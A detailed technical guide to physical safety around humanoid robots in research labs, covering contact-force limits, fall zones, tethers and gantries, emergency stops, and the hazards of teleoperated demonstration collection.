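The 3 kg in the example is an estimate. Under the standard's rule, an arm's effective mass is the mass of whatever it carries plus half the mass of its moving parts. Zanella and colleagues note that this rule is usually too cautious, but in some postures the true effective mass is higher than the estimate, and then the calculated speed is not safe.

They also criticise the standard for treating a clamped body part as free to move away, even though it lowers the permitted force for clamping. This makes a large difference for light parts such as hands. In the standard's model, a 3 kg gripper can come down on a hand at up to 0.72 m/s without exceeding the clamping limit. If the hand is pinned flat on a table, the correct figure is about 0.30 m/s. Such an accident is likely where people work beside humanoids, since someone may be putting a cup back as the robot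 reaches for it.

The chest limit may be too high even for brief contact. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (2022), tested 112 people at 28 points on the body. For clamping, they pressed a probe slowly into the skin until the volunteer triggered a switch that released it. For impacts, they swung a weighted pendulum at the volunteer, a little faster each time, until it hurt. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they wouldn't tense up before the blow. The study's doctors ruled out testing the neck muscle because a blow there might affect vital nerves.

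With a blunt, padded pendulum, the third quartile for pain was 106 N on the breastbone and 114 N on the chest muscle, well under half the standard's limit of 280 N. To stay within 106 N, the arm in the example could move at only 0.4 m/s. The fingertips, however, tolerated 391 N, more than the standard allows.

The chest results come from only 20 people for the breastbone and 10 for the muscle. Straps and cushions held the volunteers in place, so they could not recoil as freely as a person standing in a lab. Pain can also occur without injury. Han and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested 40 men and found that pain began at average forces of 24 to 107 N, depending on the body part, while the most they could bear was 90 to 430 N. An impact at the standard's chest limit would therefore probably hurt many people without injuring them.

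Results still differ considerably between studies. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han and colleagues (2024) compared their own impact tests with earlier ones and attributed the differences to how each study made contact. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, are collecting data for a test dummy that would detect painful contact, which might eventually resolve some of these differences. For now, a lab should probably treat 280 N on the chest as an upper limit and aim well below it.

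### Where both methods break down for humanoids

ISO/TS 15066 was written for industrial robots, and the 2025 revision only partly changes that. ISO (2025) excludes mobility hazards from part 1 when a robot is part of a mobile platform. Akshay Chalana, a reader commenting under The Robot Report's article, wrote that a humanoid can now count as an industrial robot, but that the standard does not cover the dangers of its walking.

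Walking makes the separation distance in particular harder to set. The 2.1 m line around the stand works because the robot can't leave the stand. When a robot walks, the area it can reach moves with it, so the line has to allow for everywhere it could get to before it stops. It may need a step or two to stop, depending on where it is in its stride when the command arrives. At its top speed of 2 m/s, a G1 that always stopped within 0.8 seconds and 0.8 m would need the 2.7 m calculated earlier, plus its arm's reach if the system tracks only its trunk, but that figure is a guess without a guaranteed stopping distance. The lab also has to allow for the robot's fall zone in case it loses its balance while stopping.

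A safety zone could move with the robot instead. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* compares three layouts for the same fastening job: a fence, fixed sensors, and an autonomous robot with a zone that changes as it moves. A moving zone would suit a humanoid better than one taped on the floor, but sensors on the robot's body would have to distinguish its own swinging arms from a person's. The size of the zone would also still depend on the missing stopping distance.

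Contact limits are also hard to meet, because a walking robot puts much more mass behind a collision than an arm does. For a 35 kg G1 walking into someone's chest at 1 m/s, the formula gives about 680 N. Fraunhofer IPA measured up to 530 N at about that speed. Both figures are far above the 280 N limit. The formula may overestimate the force because it treats the robot as a single rigid mass, whereas real joints give way a little. By the formula, the G1 would have to walk at about 0.4 m/s to meet the limit.

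The policy may command any speed the motors allow. If the 3 kg arm swung at 4 m/s instead of 2, it would hit the chest with over 1,000 N. Even if a policy has moved the arm gently in a thousand trials, that doesn't count as a limit. Under DGUV's rules, testers must ignore any cap on speed or force that is not a safety function, and assume the highest speed and force the robot can produce.

A humanoid therefore needs a separate layer between the policy and the motors. Zanella and colleagues describe one kind, a safety filter, which checks each command and changes it as little as possible to keep the robot within a set limit. Another kind puts a fixed limit on the energy the controller can use for movement. They cite a study in which a learning system completed its task within such an energy limit, but warn that current methods are often built for one task, which makes them hard to combine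 with AI controllers.

For arms on a fixed stand, a filter could keep the hands below 1 m/s whenever someone is close and let them move faster when the floor is empty. Limiting leg speed is harder because slowing a recovery step can cause a fall. The filter also has to be reliable enough to count as a safety function. If it runs on the same computer as the policy, one crash could disable both.

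## From 2013: Gantries, tethers and falls in legged robot laboratories

In December 2013, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held trials in Florida for robots meant to work in disaster areas. Teams controlled the robots remotely as they did tasks such as opening a door, turning a valve and crossing cinder blocks. According to Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge*, the robots wore tethers to catch them if they fell, and teams did almost all their other testing with a crane, hoist or tether too.

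One robot that fell was an Atlas, a humanoid made by Boston Dynamics and operated by IHMC, a Florida research institute. IHMC's final report, *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (2017), attributes the fall partly to a right knee that the team already knew was weak. Squatting to turn the valve took the knees to their torque limits. The operators forgot to stand the robot up before making it walk, and the knee collapsed.

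DARPA removed the safety lines for the 2015 finals in California. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects the teams' own accounts. At a rehearsal without safety lines, IHMC and Atkeson's own team, WPI-CMU, skipped most of the tasks. WPI-CMU thought a fall would wreck its Atlas. At the finals most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up by itself. IEEE Spectrum's *DRC Finals CMU CHIMP Gets Up After Fall* describes people rushing in with a gantry to hoist the robots back up.

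All of the top six teams made major operator errors. IHMC's Atlas fell twice on the first day. It fell first because nobody had selected the settings for a large step down. It fell again on the stairs because of haste, a software bug and wobbling probably caused by the first fall. IHMC had tested the software extensively in simulation and on a copy of the course without finding the bug, so a lab should expect robots to fall even when their software is well tested.

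Some teams had banned safety lines early in development because they thought the lines made operators too cautious and slowed progress. The lines may have slowed progress, but people also had to work beside these robots. Atlas ran on 480 volts, and WPI-CMU's engineers would not touch it without rubber gloves and two emergency stops.

Robots kept falling after the contest. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) describes a test of a NASA humanoid for bomb disposal in which 10 of 33 timed runs ended in a fall. Faulty force readings caused six of the failures, and the robot fell four times when it stubbed a toe on cinder blocks.

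### Why a stop can drop the robot

A standing humanoid uses its motors continuously. If a robot 1.8 m tall that weighs 47 kg, roughly the size of a Unitree H1, stands with its bent knees 10 cm in front of the vertical line through its centre of mass, each knee motor has to supply about 23 newton-metres to keep the legs from folding. An emergency stop that cuts the power removes that torque, and the robot falls.

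Brakes that lock the joints would help only a robot that is nearly still. To stop without falling, a moving robot has to put a foot at the capture point, which is ahead of its centre of mass by roughly its speed times 0.3 seconds, the time calculated earlier for a centre of mass at 0.9 m. At a walking speed of 1 m/s, that is 30 cm. If the robot's toes are only 15 cm ahead when the joints lock, it topples over them, so by this estimate locking the joints is safe only below about 0.5 m/s.

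Manufacturers warn about this, mostly to protect the robot. Unitree's *Guidelines for Installation and Use of Protective Brackets/Ropes* tells users not to press the emergency stop unless a rope and frame are protecting the robot, because otherwise it will suffer serious damage that the free warranty does not cover. An operator who remembers that may hesitate to press the button when a person is in danger.

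UBTECH's *Precautions* for a research humanoid describes two stop buttons. The one on the remote control stiffens every joint, and the one on the robot's back cuts the power. UBTECH warns that pressing either one can make a standing robot fall if no protective stand is holding it.

### Damping, kneeling and stepping away

The usual compromise is damping, in which the motors resist more strongly the faster a joint turns, so the knees and hips fold slowly under the robot's weight. Most of the fall's energy turns into heat in the motors, and the robot lands more gently. But the robot isn't balancing as it goes down, and its trunk may tip in any direction.

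A controlled kneel takes longer because the robot must first get both feet on the floor, then lower its centre of mass while keeping it over the feet, and turn its motors off once its knees are down. Agility has a humanoid that kneels. Sitting works the same way if there is something to sit on. According to MYBOTSHOP, neither the G1's squat mode nor its seated mode includes balance control, so both are poor emergency reactions. When an H1 sits down, someone has to hold a bracket on its back.

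The robot could also keep its balance and step away from the person. This would be best for someone standing beside it, because the robot wouldn't fall, but it depends on the same software that may have caused the emergency.

| Reaction | What must still work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting power | Nothing | The robot falls at once |
| Stiffening the joints | Joint controllers and battery, or brakes | A moving robot topples like a pole |
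| Damping | Motor electronics and usually the battery | The robot sinks without balancing |
| Kneeling or sitting | Leg motors, joint and tilt sensors, balance software, battery | It needs time and clear floor |
| Stepping away | All of the above, plus sensors that locate people and free floor | It fails if the policy is at fault |

A robot could try these in reverse order, dropping to a simpler reaction whenever one needs something that has failed. The simpler reaction must not depend on a computer that has crashed.

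Software can also detect a loss of balance before anyone needs the emergency stop. WPI-CMU's software continuously estimated the capture point, correcting for outside forces, and halted the current movement if the estimate indicated a fall. When the robot's head guard caught on a door frame at the rehearsal, the software delayed the next step and kept both feet on the floor. During a drilling task the robot nearly pushed itself over, but the software froze it in time for the operator to recover its balance. Atkeson and colleagues found that the position of the centre of mass usually gave a warning too late because it ignores speed, while the pressure under the feet gave too many false alarms.

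*No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, credits these checks with helping the team avoid failures that would have required people to step in. But no robot at the finals moved fast enough to lose control through speed alone. A policy that makes a robot run or dance would leave an operator much less time to react.

### How hard and how far a robot falls

The centre of mass of the 1.8 m robot is about 0.9 m above the floor. If the robot falls flat, it releases about 415 joules (47 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.9 m), the same energy as a 10 kg weight dropped from 4.2 m.

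If the robot falls like a rigid rod pivoting at the feet, all of that energy becomes rotational energy. Its head then hits the floor at a speed equal to the square root of 3 × gravity × height, which is about 7.3 m/s. An object dropped from the same height would land at 5.9 m/s. The head lands faster because the lower parts of the rod, which fall a shorter distance, transfer some of their energy to it.

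The fall starts slowly. A rod of this height released at 5 degrees from vertical takes about a second to reach 45 degrees, but only another quarter of a second to hit the floor, so someone who waits until the robot is obviously falling has almost no time to move.

Nobody should try to catch the robot as it falls. To stop it within 30 cm, a person who grabs it 1.5 m up its body when it has reached 45 degrees would have to push with an average force of about 620 newtons, roughly the weight of a 63 kg person, with their arms stretched out. The robot may also be swinging its arms and stepping to regain its balance, and its joints can trap the person's fingers. One operator has been hurt catching a falling humanoid. UBTECH mentions that a standing robot needs "external assistance" after its joints freeze, but this should come from a gantry.

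The fall zone extends as far as the robot's height plus the length of its arm and the distance it may walk before it lands. With an assumed arm length of 0.7 m, the 1.8 m robot can strike something 2.5 m from its feet. This estimate is slightly cautious because the robot's shoulders are lower than the top of its head. If the robot staggers at 1 m/s for one second, the fall zone grows to 3.5 m. At 2 m/s for 1.3 seconds, it would be about 5.1 m.

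Staggering before a fall is common enough to take into account. Popular Science's *Twilight of the Bipeds* describes a 400-pound (180 kg) Atlas at the 2015 finals that veered sideways at increasing speed and came dangerously close to a concrete divider before it fell. A robot may go further on a slope. UW Robot Learning (2024), a University of Washington lab, does not let anyone, including the operator, stand downhill of its four-legged robot.

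The distance has to be measured from everywhere the robot might be. If the 1.8 m robot may walk anywhere in a 2 m square, a 3.5 m fall zone on every side makes the exclusion zone 9 m across. Many labs don't have that much floor space. Fraunhofer IPA has experimented with a headset that overlays the area a humanoid could hit in a fall on the wearer's view of the real robot, which could help people who find that distance hard to picture.

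### The clearances manufacturers recommend

The instructions for current humanoids are much vaguer. In the *G1 Brochure* (2025), Unitree asks for a sufficient safe distance "between the humanoid robot and the humanoid robot", presumably meaning between the robot and people. The table compares this with other instructions, including MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree H2 User Manual*, AgiBot's *Startup Guide* for its X2 humanoid and Unitree's *Go I User Manual* for a four-legged robot. It also includes *Handling the Robots*, the rules of B-Human, a German robot football team that uses two small Booster humanoids.

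| Robot | Source | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | *G1 Brochure* | "Sufficient safe distance", no figure |
| Unitree H1 | MYBOTSHOP | No figure in the start-up instructions |
| Unitree H2 | MYBOTSHOP | "Adequate clearance", no figure |
| AgiBot X2 | AgiBot | 0.5 m around the robot before it gets up from the floor |
| Booster T1 and K1 | B-Human | No distance, but hands, arms and heads must stay above the robot's height |
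| Unitree Go1 (four legs) | Unitree | At least 3 m from crowds and obstacles |

The largest distance is for a four-legged robot, which is much less likely than a humanoid to topple onto anyone. AgiBot's half-metre clearance may be enough to keep the X2 from hitting furniture as it gets up, but any robot taller than half a metre could fall beyond that distance.

B-Human, by contrast, lets people stand next to a walking robot and considers the robot walking into someone's leg no more dangerous than a small child doing so. That may be reasonable for a small football robot, but Fraunhofer IPA measured about 420 newtons when a walking G1's knee hit a gauge, well above the 260-newton limit for brief contact with a person's lower leg. People also couldn't keep their heads above a full-size humanoid.

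For a G1, the fall zone calculation gives about 2.8 m, the sum of 1.3 m of height, 0.45 m of arm and 1 m of staggering. Without a better figure from Unitree, a lab could use 3 m as a starting point at low speed and about 4 m at the robot's top speed of 2 m/s.

### Frames, gantries and cranes

A tether can make the fall zone much smaller. If a fixed hook is 0.9 m above the robot's shoulders, the shoulders can't get more than 0.9 m from the spot below the hook, and even a kicking leg stays within about 2 m.

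A fixed frame is the simplest support and suits a robot that balances or works in one place. A rolling gantry allows the robot to walk, but someone usually has to push it and may end up inside the fall zone. A robot falling sideways can also pull the gantry over. A crane on overhead rails has no legs for the robot to hit and lets the handler stand further away, but its trolley has to keep up with the robot. In the Valkyrie tests, drag from the safety hoist was one of several reasons the robot could not finish a step.

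Unitree's G1 and H1 hang from two points at the shoulders, which limits twisting and puts the load straight into the trunk. A single point on the head is easier to reach and keeps the straps away from the arms, but it lets the robot spin more freely, and the neck carries the whole weight unless the lifting point connects directly to the frame of the trunk.

The tether should be slack whenever the robot is balancing. A tight tether carries part of the robot's weight, so the forces under its feet differ from those its policy was trained on. Lifting the feet off the floor is worse. B-Human forbids lifting its robots in walk mode because learned policies may start harmful movements without ground contact, and in 2025 humanoids thrashed violently while suspended.

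Too much slack is also dangerous, because the robot picks up speed before the tether catches it. Suppose the 47 kg robot drops 0.3 m and the tether then stops it over another 0.05 m. The tether has to absorb the energy of the whole 0.35 m:

average force = weight × (1 + drop / stopping distance) = 461 × (1 + 0.3 / 0.05) ≈ 3,200 N

The average force is 3.2 kN, seven times the robot's weight. If the strap behaves like a spring, its force starts at zero and grows as it stretches, so the peak is twice the average, or about 6.5 kN.

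A hoist rated for 50 kg could therefore lift this robot but might fail when catching it. Lifting gear has some reserve strength, but it is rated for smooth lifts. By these figures, the hook, straps, frame and hoist should all be rated for at least 330 kg, or about 660 kg if the strap is springy. A knot can also greatly weaken a rope, so a sewn sling with a marked rating is better than the knotted rope in Unitree's instructions.

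Reducing the slack to 0.1 m cuts the average force to 1.4 kN and still leaves enough room for the body to bob a few centimetres as the robot walks. For the original drop, a shock absorber that stops the robot over 0.3 m instead of 0.05 m would reduce the force to about 0.9 kN, but the robot would travel 0.6 m in total, and its knees would probably hit the floor before it stopped. A reel that locks like a car seat belt avoids most of this trade-off because it takes up slack as the robot moves.

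The tether's sideways pull can tip a rolling gantry. Suppose a 60 kg gantry is 2.2 m high and 1.2 m wide, and the tether pulls with 3.2 kN at 20 degrees from vertical. The overturning moment is about 2.4 kN·m, but the gantry's weight and the downward pull resist with only about 2.2 kN·m, so the gantry starts to tip. The pull is brief, so the gantry may only rock, but nobody should stand next to its legs.

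### Lifting, arming, lowering and releasing the robot

The procedure below combines the manufacturers' instructions with B-Human's rules. It requires an operator with the remote control, a spotter with a second stop, a handler at the hoist and a helper. The manuals rarely specify where people should stand, so most of the positions here are based on the fall zone.

1. The handler and helper bring the robot to the gantry with its power off. UBTECH requires a special transfer device and forbids one person to move the robot alone. They attach the straps, one person on each side. The operator checks the battery, which AgiBot wants more than half full, and makes sure that the remote control belongs to this robot.

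2. The handler stands beside the gantry and raises the robot until its feet are clear of the floor. The helper untangles the limbs without getting underneath. On an H1, the helper also turns the arms inward and tips the feet up as far as they go.

3. The helper switches on the battery and leaves the exclusion zone. The X2 takes about a minute to start, like the G1. The H1's ankles move to their limits with an audible click, after which MYBOTSHOP has users wait another 30 seconds.

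4. With everyone out of reach, the operator selects damping mode and then the standing posture. The operator and the spotter should each try their stop now, while the tether is holding the robot. This is also the time to try new software that commands individual joints, because on the H2 such commands bypass the built-in balance safeguards.

5. The handler lowers the robot until both feet are flat on the floor, while the spotter watches from the side for any tilt. AgiBot has users let the rope go slack before they start the balance program. With the rope slack and no balance program running, the robot stands on stiff legs and could tip over, so the slack should be only a few centimetres.

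6. The operator starts the balance program while everyone else stays outside the fall zone. An H1 begins by marching in place, and the operator switches it to standing before anyone approaches.

7. If the test requires a free robot, the handler lowers the hook and the helper approaches from behind to take it off. Until then, the operator can press the stop and the tether will catch the robot. Once the hook is off, the same button could bring the robot down on the helper. The helper should therefore call out when the hook comes off and again when clear. A quick-release hook with a long cord would avoid the approach altogether.

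8. Everyone stays outside the fall zone during the test. The handler keeps the gantry ready but doesn't follow the robot with it.

9. To recover a standing robot, the operator first makes it stand still. The helper attaches the hook from behind and leaves. The handler tightens the rope, and only then does the operator select damping mode. The helper returns to switch off the battery, or both batteries at the same time on an H1.

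10. If the robot has fallen, nobody approaches until the operator has put it in damping mode, because some robots can get up by themselves. The helper switches off the power, and the handler and helper attach the straps and let the hoist do the lifting.

B-Human also requires people to keep their hands away from the robot's lower legs, which can injure or even sever a finger. They may grip the handle only from below, palm up, because a hand reaching over the top could get stuck in the head area.

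After a fall, the robot should go back to step 4 before it walks again. IHMC found that the two falls its Atlas took had shifted the structure of the robot's chest and thrown off its calibration. The robot completed all eight tasks the next day, but its damaged hip made it lurch to one side during a victory walk, according to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*.

A lab without a gantry can start some robots from a chair, but this puts a person right next to the robot as it stands up. Unitree's *G1 User Manual* forbids touching the robot while it moves, yet tells users to hold its shoulder as it rises from the chair, which a gantry would make unnecessary.

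### Wireless stops

A wireless stop lets the spotter stay outside the fall zone, but it works only if the signal reaches the robot. Unitree's *Go1 User Manual* (2021) limits the separate emergency brake remote to 10 m, with no obstructions or electromagnetic interference. If the spotter stands 5 m from a robot that walks directly away at 2 m/s, the robot is out of range in 2.5 seconds. Each remote also works with only one robot, so a spotter who picks up the wrong one can't stop the robot they are watching.

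MYBOTSHOP lists the range of the G1's remote control as over 100 m in the open. Steel racks, walls and other radio traffic may reduce this considerably indoors. The lab should test the stop from every place where a spotter might stand, with all the usual Wi-Fi equipment running and the robot on its tether.

If a remote stop control sends a signal only when someone presses stop, the robot keeps going after the connection fails, possibly without anyone noticing. A safer remote sends a signal many times a second, and a timer in the robot, called a watchdog, triggers a safe reaction when the signals stop arriving. If the watchdog waits 0.2 seconds for a signal, a robot walking at 2 m/s covers 0.4 m before it reacts.

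On a legged robot, a watchdog that triggers damping would cause a fall every time the radio failed briefly. Engineers would soon be tempted to lengthen the time limit or switch the watchdog off. A better design would have the robot stop walking and keep its balance when the signal fails, and use damping only if somebody presses the stop button or balancing fails.

Teams at the 2015 finals had similar trouble with their control links. WPI-CMU lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes while the robot stood in front of the stairs. CHIMP, a robot with tracks on its limbs, apparently lost contact while driving and crashed the car. Atkeson and colleagues point out that CHIMP could easily have stopped the car by itself if its team had programmed it to.

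The person holding the stop also has to see and hear what is happening. When IHMC's Atlas began to lurch on its victory walk, the crowd yelled, but the operators were in a garage and couldn't hear. Operators may watch less closely as robots improve. In *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), IHMC reports that its newer humanoid, Alex, can open and walk through doors and sort objects in tens of seconds with little attention from an operator.

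If UBTECH's remote stop doesn't work in time, the user is supposed to press the button on the robot's back, which means running up behind a robot that is out of control. A second wireless stop on a separate radio link, or a wired one at the edge of the exclusion zone, would be much safer.

A dead battery or automatic shut-off can also disable a stop. The gamepads for B-Human's robots switch themselves off after ten minutes without use. If a spotter relies on one as a stop control and hasn't touched it for ten minutes because the test is going well, pressing the button will do nothing.

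## From 2017: Collecting demonstrations within reach of the robot

Everyone can stay outside the fall zone during a walking test, but demonstration data is harder to record from a distance, because a person has to supply every movement and somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt. Spano's *Teleoperating Humanoids Robots using Standard VR Headsets* reviews 23 papers from 2017 to 2021 in which researchers controlled humanoids with consumer headsets. The work has since moved out of the laboratory. Sixth Tone's *Inside China's Robot Training Factory* describes a 4,000-square-metre site in Shanghai where young operators guide robots through thousands of everyday tasks.

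### Five ways to record a movement

The most direct method is to move the robot's arm through the task by hand. Robotics Center's *Teleoperation*, a vendor's glossary entry, lists this as kinesthetic teaching. Sensors in the joints record the path, and the motors usually support the arm's weight so it feels light. The person touches the robot the whole time, with fingers near its elbow and wrist joints. If the software has the wrong weight for the gripper, the arm may sink or rise as soon as the person lets go.

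Pulling the hand of a free-standing humanoid also pulls the whole robot. If a 35 kg G1's toes are 10 cm ahead of its centre of mass, a steady forward pull of about 43 newtons at a height of 0.8 m can tip it, unless it leans back or steps towards the person pulling. Hand guiding is much safer with the robot's pelvis bolted to a stand and its motors limited to a torque that a person can resist.

The data collector moves a lightweight leader arm by hand, and the robot's arm, the follower, copies its joint angles. In ALOHA, a low-cost system from 2023, the leader has the same design as the follower. *NuExo* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how other researchers extended the idea to industrial arms and to frames that people wear. The data collector often works close to the robot to see the objects. The leader arm is so light that an elbow or a loose cable can knock it, and the follower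 may copy the movement with the full strength of its motors.

A headset tracks its own position and that of two hand controllers. Software turns the controllers' positions into targets for the robot's wrists, then calculates joint angles that put the wrists there. Some data collectors stand next to the robot, though they could sit in another building. In WIRED's *Operating a Humanoid With Your Body Is a Hot Job*, a reporter watched a worker in a headset march around a mock apartment in Shenzhen while a small Unitree humanoid beside them copied their movements.

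Standing close to the robot can also make collection faster. Ze, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a headset system on a G1 in *TWIST2*. An expert recorded ten demonstrations in 43 seconds while standing beside the robot and watching it directly, and in 60 seconds using the robot's cameras. A novice was faster with the cameras, but experienced data collectors under time pressure have a reason to stand within reach.

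A motion-capture suit sends the movement of the whole body, including the legs. *Prescient teleoperation of humanoid robots* (2021) used a suit with 17 motion sensors. A similar suit in *Real-Time Whole-Body Teleoperation of a Humanoid Robot Using IMU-Based Motion Capture* (2026) makes a G1 walk, sit, turn and bow along with the wearer. Other systems track the body with cameras around the room, as in *CLOT* (2026), where the operator also wears a headset. The robot tries to copy every movement, so if the operator nudges a cable aside with one foot, the robot may kick. In one viral video, a robot kicks its own teleoperator.

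An exoskeleton is a jointed frame strapped to the data collector's arms, with sensors that measure how the arms move. The NuExo exoskeleton weighs 5.2 kg and has its own motors, which are a hazard to the wearer even when the robot is off. Zhong and colleagues moved one motor from the shoulder to the elbow because shoulder motors can get in the way of the wearer's head when the arm is raised. NuExo includes an emergency stop. Because the wearer can't drop an exoskeleton like a handheld controller, the stop on any such frame should leave the joints loose enough for the wearer to get out, and the straps should open with one hand.

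### The jump at start-up

Suppose the robot's arm hangs at its side while the data collector's hand is raised, and the robot's hand would have to move 60 cm to match. When the connection is switched on, the software gives the robot the data collector's pose as its target. The motors push harder the further each joint is from its target, so the arm starts with a jerk. If the hand covers the 60 cm in 0.3 seconds, it averages 2 m/s. At that speed, the 3 kg arm in the earlier example would hit a person's chest with about 530 N.

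NVIDIA's *PICO VR Whole-body Teleop*, a guide to controlling a G1 with a headset, warns that the robot "instantly snaps" to the operator's pose, and tells operators to align themselves with the robot first. In another mode, the robot may stand still even when badly aligned, then move erratically once the operator's arms move.

For arms, the software can prevent the jump by copying changes in pose instead of the pose itself:

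robot's target = robot's starting pose + (person's current pose − person's starting pose)

At the start, the part in brackets is zero, so the robot's target is where it already is. In *M3-Tele* (2026), the software records both starting poses for every episode. Hugging Face's *Isaac Teleop*, a guide to open-source robot software, combines this method with a clutch, a grip on the controller that the data collector squeezes to move the arm. Each squeeze starts from the arm's measured position, so the data collector can let go, move their hand somewhere more comfortable and squeeze again without making the arm jump.

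Copying changes works less well for a whole-body suit, because a robot whose knees are always bent 20 degrees more than the wearer's may not be able to balance. TWIST2 instead moves the robot gradually from its last pose to the person's current one after a pause. Spread over two seconds, the 60 cm jump is still a sweep at 0.3 m/s, and a colleague's face may be in the way. Another guide to the G1, by botrunner64, tells the wearer to keep still and match the paused pose before resuming.

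It would be better if the software did not connect until the poses matched. A system in *Puppeteer Your Robot* (2024) has a similar safeguard. The user moves a virtual robot, and the real one follows. The software stops sending commands if the two drift too far apart, if the virtual robot moves too fast, or if the connection fails, and the user must realign the robots before it resumes.

Some programs also move the robot before anyone takes control. Hugging Face's example moves every joint to a default position when it starts, unless the user turns this off, so everyone should be out of the robot's reach before anyone launches the program. NVIDIA's *isaac_ros_unitree_g1_teleop_bringup* is safer by default on a real G1, because the policy has no influence until the operator raises a setting from 0 to 1. The guide requires the area to be free of people before the operator raises it.

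### When tracking fails

A headset can lose track of a controller behind the data collector's back, and loose trousers can cover the trackers on their legs. NVIDIA requires tight-fitting trousers because baggy ones may cause dangerous motion. When the software loses track of a hand, it can repeat the last command, predict the next one or hold the robot still. Holding still is usually best for the arms, but a legged robot must also keep its balance.

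The return of the signal is also dangerous because the data collector has probably moved in the meantime, so the robot could jump as it can at start-up. *TeleHairing* (2026) tested this with a haircutting robot and a mannequin. In five trials, the researchers repeatedly covered and uncovered the marker that the robot was tracking, and the system found it again 23 times. The system held the robot almost still during each gap, then took a new reference position, so the first step afterwards was small. The researchers caution that this doesn't guarantee safety near a person's head.

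In *HELP* (2026), a policy fills very short gaps in the headset's commands, and the robot holds its pose if the gap lasts too long. Filling the gaps makes the recordings smoother, but it also means the policy briefly moves the robot while everyone in the room believes a person is moving it.

A watchdog can trigger the hold when commands stop arriving, but it won't react to wrong commands that arrive on time. Hugging Face's software therefore limits how far the target for the robot's hand can move with each command, to 10 cm by default. This catches a tracking error that puts the hand across the room, but it is a poor speed limit because at 30 commands a second it would allow 3 m/s.

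### How far the robot moves after the person stops

Suppose a data collector sweeps one hand sideways at 1 m/s, and the robot copies the movement one second late. If a colleague reaches across the table during the sweep, the data collector may need half a second to notice and stop. The robot keeps moving for another second, so its hand travels 1.5 m after the colleague reaches in.

Delays this long have occurred in practice. In *TWIST*, Ze, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured a delay of about 0.9 seconds on a system that predates TWIST2. Turning the captured movement into targets took 0.7 seconds, and the policy took the other 0.2.

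*ExtremControl* (2026) estimated the delays of about ten humanoid systems by comparing the operator's movements with the robot's in published videos. The table shows five of them, with how far the robot's hand still travels after the operator stops.

| System | Input | Estimated delay | Travel after a stop, at 1 m/s | Highest speed for 10 cm of travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExtremControl | Motion capture | 0.054 s | 5 cm | 1.9 m/s |
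| OmniH2O | Headset | 0.185 s | 19 cm | 0.54 m/s |
| TWIST2 | Headset | 0.234 s | 23 cm | 0.43 m/s |
| HOMIE | Exoskeleton | 0.454 s | 45 cm | 0.22 m/s |
| TWIST | Motion capture | Over 0.7 s | Over 70 cm | Under 0.14 m/s |

The TWIST2 paper gives a delay of less than 0.1 seconds on the grounds that every part of the system sends data more than 50 times a second, but data sent that often can still arrive late. The video estimate is probably the better guide for someone standing nearby, since it includes the time the motors take to move the arm. The ExtremControl researchers had an interest in making rival systems look slow, but anyone can repeat their measurements on the same videos.

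A stop command should go straight to the robot's controller so that it doesn't wait behind movement commands. The robot also has to discard any movements it has stored. The software in *Understanding and Mitigating Network Latency Effect on Teleoperated-Robot with Extended Reality* (2025) keeps a queue of positions that the robot has received but not yet reached. The queue smooths the robot's motion when the network is unreliable, but if a stop didn't empty the queue, the robot could finish the old movement when someone restarted it.

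### Wrong scale and wrong direction

People and robots differ in size, so the software usually has to scale the person's movements. ExtremControl measures the height of the wearer's pelvis and the length of their arms, then adjusts the targets to the robot's proportions. Without this scaling, a tall data collector reaching 0.7 m forward would send a G1 a target well beyond its reach. A whole-body policy may respond by leaning or stepping forward, towards anyone standing across the table.

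Scaling up is more dangerous. In *KUKAloha* (2026), researchers control an industrial arm with a desktop leader about one-seventh its size. If the leader's tip moves at 0.3 m/s, the robot's tip moves at about 2.1 m/s. They use the leader only for coarse positioning, and software assists with the precise part of the task. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a system with several scaling factors. If a data collector forgets to change the factor between tasks, a gesture that moved the robot 10 cm in the morning might move it 30 cm in the afternoon. A small test movement with nobody within the robot's reach would reveal the mistake.

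The robot can also move in the wrong direction. In NVIDIA's second guide, the headset uses its position when it connects as the reference. Someone who reconnects while facing sideways could push a controller forward and see the robot's hand go left.

A speed cap limits the harm from all these mistakes if the software applies it after scaling. The software in *PAPRLE (Plug-And-Play Robotic Limb Environment)* (2025) checks each command for collisions and joint limits, then caps the speed of every joint. But the operator can change these settings, and the joint caps don't directly limit the speed of the hand. If the shoulder and elbow each turn at 1 radian per second in the same direction, a hand 0.45 m from the shoulder and 0.25 m from the elbow moves at up to 0.7 m/s.

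*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a filter between the teleoperator's commands and the robot, which is useful because most whole-body controllers take no account of surrounding objects. But the filter checks only the commands. A whole-body policy that carries them out may still swing an arm out to keep the robot balanced, so the robot also needs speed and torque limits between the policy and the motors.

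### Force feedback and headsets

Some leader devices push back so that the data collector can feel what the robot touches. WIRED's reporter wore a glove that let him feel a ball placed in a robot's hand. A glove can't push very hard, but NimbRo, a team that built a remote-controlled robot for an international competition, put full-size robot arms at the operator's station too. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes two kinds of stop for the station. One made the arms hold their position but let the support crew move them by hand, and the other cut the power and locked the brakes. The first is more useful if someone's wrist is trapped, because locked brakes would keep it there.

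A separate operator station keeps the data collector away from the main robot. This is especially valuable for someone in a headset, who sees the robot's camera feed instead of the room. They can walk into the robot or its gantry, and may not see a colleague. When Ze and colleagues removed TWIST2's moving neck and left the camera fixed, a novice succeeded in only 7 of 17 attempts, down from 10 of 12, because objects were outside the camera's view. A person approaching from the side would be just as hard to see.

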